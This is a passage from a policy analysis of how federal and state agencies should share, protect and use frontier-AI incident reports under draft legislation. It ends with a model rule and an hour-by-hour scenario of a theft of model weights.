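An attorney general doesn't run the state's emergency response. Sending reports to the attorney general first also encourages developers to write them as if for a courtroom. A state emergency office would act faster, though few of these offices know anything about frontier AI.

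The better choice is for the governor to name a single safety office with a phone line staffed at night. The attorney general could then ask that office for a required report. Having a single office gives the state one place to store the documents and makes clear who is responsible if they leak.

The June draft sets no security conditions for opting in, so every attorney general in the country could receive the reports. States should first show that they can protect them, as state utility commissions must before receiving PJM's market data.

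### Should a state be able to use the information against the company?

The argument for banning regulatory use of the information companies give CAISI is that they may otherwise share as little as they can. With a ban, a developer's lawyer can let the engineers talk freely, and the public may gain more from finding a dangerous flaw early than from collecting a fine later.

It is hard to tell how much difference a ban would make. Developers have cooperated with CAISI without one, though their unpublished agreements may already limit how governments use the results.

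The ban in section 5304(d) would seriously weaken enforcement. It covers "information" and makes no exception for facts that a government learns independently. A developer could tell CAISI about a security weakness and then argue that no state may penalize it for that weakness. A court might reject the argument, but the state would first have to litigate it.

The ban also has no emergency exception. If Congress combined it with the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, the Commerce Secretary might be unable to use volunteered test data to suspend a model that the data showed to be dangerous. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A complete ban would also prevent the government from using volunteered data to require those fixes.

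Supporters of the ban can reply that regulators could still ask a company to fix the problem, and could collect their own evidence if it refused. They might also argue that without the ban, nobody in government would have learned about the problem. That is a fair point about volunteered test results, but it doesn't justify protecting a report the company has to file anyway.

On balance, the ban should apply only to penalties based on volunteered information. It should still let officials act to prevent imminent harm, punish a developer for lying to the agency, and use facts obtained independently. For required reports passed between governments, it is enough to limit the use of the shared copy as evidence, with an exception for late or false reports.

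### Notice or consent

Requiring the company's consent to sharing is reasonable for volunteered information, but any company veto is hard to defend for required reports. Notifying the company lets it correct mistakes and identify sensitive passages without letting it block the transfer. Sharing without notice is the fastest option, and sometimes the only sensible one when the company is under criminal investigation.

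The June draft doesn't require anyone to notify a company when its report goes to a state. A state attorney general who wants to sue must normally notify the federal Attorney General and CAISI's director first. The federal Attorney General can join the case or put it on hold by suing over the same violations.

The simplest way to give developers notice about required reports is to publish a list of the states that receive them, so a developer knows before filing who will read its report. The agency should then confirm the transfer to the developer on the day it happens. In an emergency, the agency can send the report before notifying the developer.

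### Protection from public-records laws

Sections 102, 111, 112 and 121 of the June draft do not expressly ban releasing these reports under state records laws. Section 5304(d) comes closest, because it provides that volunteered information may not "be made public" and doesn't limit this to federal agencies. But it probably wouldn't cover most of what a state could receive by opting in. The draft would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity law to 2035, but that law protects threat indicators, not AI incident reports.

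Section 121 would preempt state laws on AI model development but preserve state provisions on "the handling of information received under this Act". A state could therefore pass its own law exempting the reports from disclosure. Until it did, a journalist could cite the same words to argue that Congress expected ordinary state records laws to apply.

Without a federal ban on disclosure, a report is only as secure as the records law that protects any copy of it least. A ban modeled on the one for CEII would solve that problem. There is a reasonable case for leaving disclosure to the states, because their legislatures answer to their own voters about open government and a federal ban could hide a state agency's failure to act on a warning. The ban should cover the report and its annex but still allow officials to disclose that an incident occurred and what they did about it.

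The federal exemptions also need changes. Section 112(o) exempts audit reports from FOIA but doesn't cite paragraph (b)(3), as a modern Exemption 3 statute must. A court might read the clause as removing the reports from FOIA altogether, but the drafters can avoid that dispute by adding the citation, as section 5304(d) does. Section 5(r) of the FRONTIER Act has the same omission.

The July bill also requires developers to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of the documents they redact for publication under section 4. Its specific FOIA exemption covers only section 5, so only FOIA's general exemptions would protect the full text of developers' safety frameworks.

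### Onward sharing and security

Under the June draft, CAISI's director must limit access to people with a specific need to know. The draft doesn't impose this duty on state attorneys general, who could give a report to another state agency or to a private law firm helping them with a lawsuit.

A workable compromise on onward sharing is to require the original sender's written approval, except when someone needs part of the information to prevent death or serious injury. A complete ban is easy to enforce, but it would stop a state from warning a hospital under attack. If each recipient could decide whether to share a document, the sender would eventually lose track of who has it.

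Section 111(k)(2)(F) leaves "secure transmission" to regulations. That phrase covers sending the report but not what happens to it once it is in a state's computer system. The statute itself should require the recipient to name the report's readers and record each time one of them opens or copies it.

Access logs take effort to maintain and can reveal an investigation, but without them an agency may never find out which copy leaked. If a small state can't maintain them, its officials could read the technical annex on a federal computer instead of storing a copy.

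### Return, penalties and expiry

Destroying copies leaves fewer for a thief to steal. But a state may need to keep a report as evidence, and its records laws may forbid early destruction. The rule can require the state to keep the short report for as long as its law requires and delete the annex once the danger has passed.

Both texts set heavy penalties for developers, but their sharing clauses set none for a state employee who leaks a report. Criminal penalties deter deliberate leaks but may make honest officials too cautious to share anything. Cutting off a careless agency's access is quicker but leaves that state's residents less protected. The rule should reserve prosecution for knowing disclosure and restore an agency's access once it fixes the problem.

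The June draft's frontier AI provisions would expire three years after enactment. An expiry date is sensible for definitions and thresholds that may soon be outdated, and it forces Congress to examine whether sharing has worked. But all of section 5304 would expire, including its confidentiality protection, and no clause would preserve that protection for information companies had already provided. Section 112 has a similar problem because it requires developers to keep audit records for five years but would expire after three. The sharing program can end on a fixed date, but protection for information already shared should continue.

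### A model rule

This rule assumes that Congress has created one federal office to receive incident reports.

1. **Duty to share.** The federal office sends every required incident report to each approved state office within 24 hours of receiving it. In return, an approved state sends the federal office the incident reports it receives, on the same terms.
2. **Emergencies.** If people face imminent death or serious injury, the developer reports to the police, the federal office and all approved state offices at the same time.
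3. **Records.** Technical details go in an annex, which the sender shares only with an agency that needs it to prevent or reduce harm. The sender shares volunteered information only with the developer's written consent, or to prevent imminent death or serious injury.
4. **Recipients.** Each governor names one safety office. The federal office approves it if it meets published security standards, and approval is automatic after 90 days without an answer. The state attorney general may obtain required reports from the safety office.
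5. **Uses.** A recipient may use a required report to respond to danger and open an investigation. It must prove any violation with other evidence, unless the report was late or false. No government may use volunteered information to penalize the developer that provided it, unless the developer lied in providing it. Independently obtained facts remain usable.
6. **Notice.** The sender tells the developer the same day who received its report, unless this would harm a criminal investigation.
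7. **Public records.** No agency may release a report, annex or volunteered information under any federal, state or local records law. This clause is an exemption under 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3).
8. **Onward sharing.** A recipient needs the sender's written approval to pass information on, except to the attorney general under clause 4 or to someone who needs it to prevent death or serious injury.
9. **Security.** Recipients name their readers, log access and report a breach to the sender and the developer within 24 hours.
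10. **Return.** Recipients delete the annex when the sender confirms that the danger has passed, unless a court case requires it.
11. **Penalties.** Anyone who knowingly discloses protected information without permission faces a fine or up to a year in prison. An agency that breaks this rule loses access until it fixes the fault.
12. **Expiry.** The sharing duties end after five years. The protections for information already shared do not.

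### A theft of model weights, hour by hour

In this example, a thief copies the weights of a California developer's most capable model. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would require a report, but the three state laws would not, because nobody has been hurt. The example uses the FRONTIER Act's deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California and New York have approved safety offices.

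| Hour | What happens | Federal office | State offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | The developer's monitoring system flags a large transfer of files | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Engineers conclude that the files contained the weights, which starts the 72 hours | Nothing yet; the report is due by Thursday at 3 p.m. | Nothing |
| 8 (Monday, 5 p.m.) | The developer asks the federal office for help and volunteers its internal security records | The records | Nothing |
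| 30 (Tuesday, 3 p.m.) | The developer files its incident report | The report and annex | Nothing yet; the federal office has 24 hours to send it |
| 48 (Wednesday, 9 a.m.) | The federal office shares the report and tells the developer | Keeps the annex | The report without the annex |
| 52 (Wednesday, 1 p.m.) | California's attorney general asks for the report | Nothing new | California's office gives the attorney general a copy |
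| 70 (Thursday, 7 a.m.) | The developer learns that someone is using the stolen model to attack a New York hospital, endangering patients | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| 72 (Thursday, 9 a.m.) | The developer files an emergency report, and police receive it too | The emergency report | Both receive the emergency report; New York also gets the part of the annex that can help the hospital |
| 96 (Friday, 9 a.m.) | A journalist requests the documents | Refuses to release them but can confirm the incident | Refuse to release them but can confirm the incident |

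New York has a day's warning before the hospital attack begins. Under the June draft, the developer would have had 15 days to file its first report, so the attack could have come before any government knew about the theft. The emergency report would then have gone to a law enforcement agency, and the state's emergency officials might not have seen it.

The rule could fail if the internal records the developer volunteered at hour 8 show that managers had known for three months about the weakness the thief used, while the developer's published safety framework described the weights as secure. California's attorney general would want those records to prove that the developer made a false statement, but the federal office couldn't send them without the developer's consent. The exception for lying wouldn't apply, because the developer told the truth when it provided the records.

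The attorney general can still demand the originals from the developer, because clause 5 doesn't protect independently obtained facts. But the short incident report may not reveal that the records exist, and the developer may have deleted them by the time anyone asks. A separate duty to preserve all records related to an incident for five years would reduce the risk of deletion, but the attorney general still might not know what to look for.
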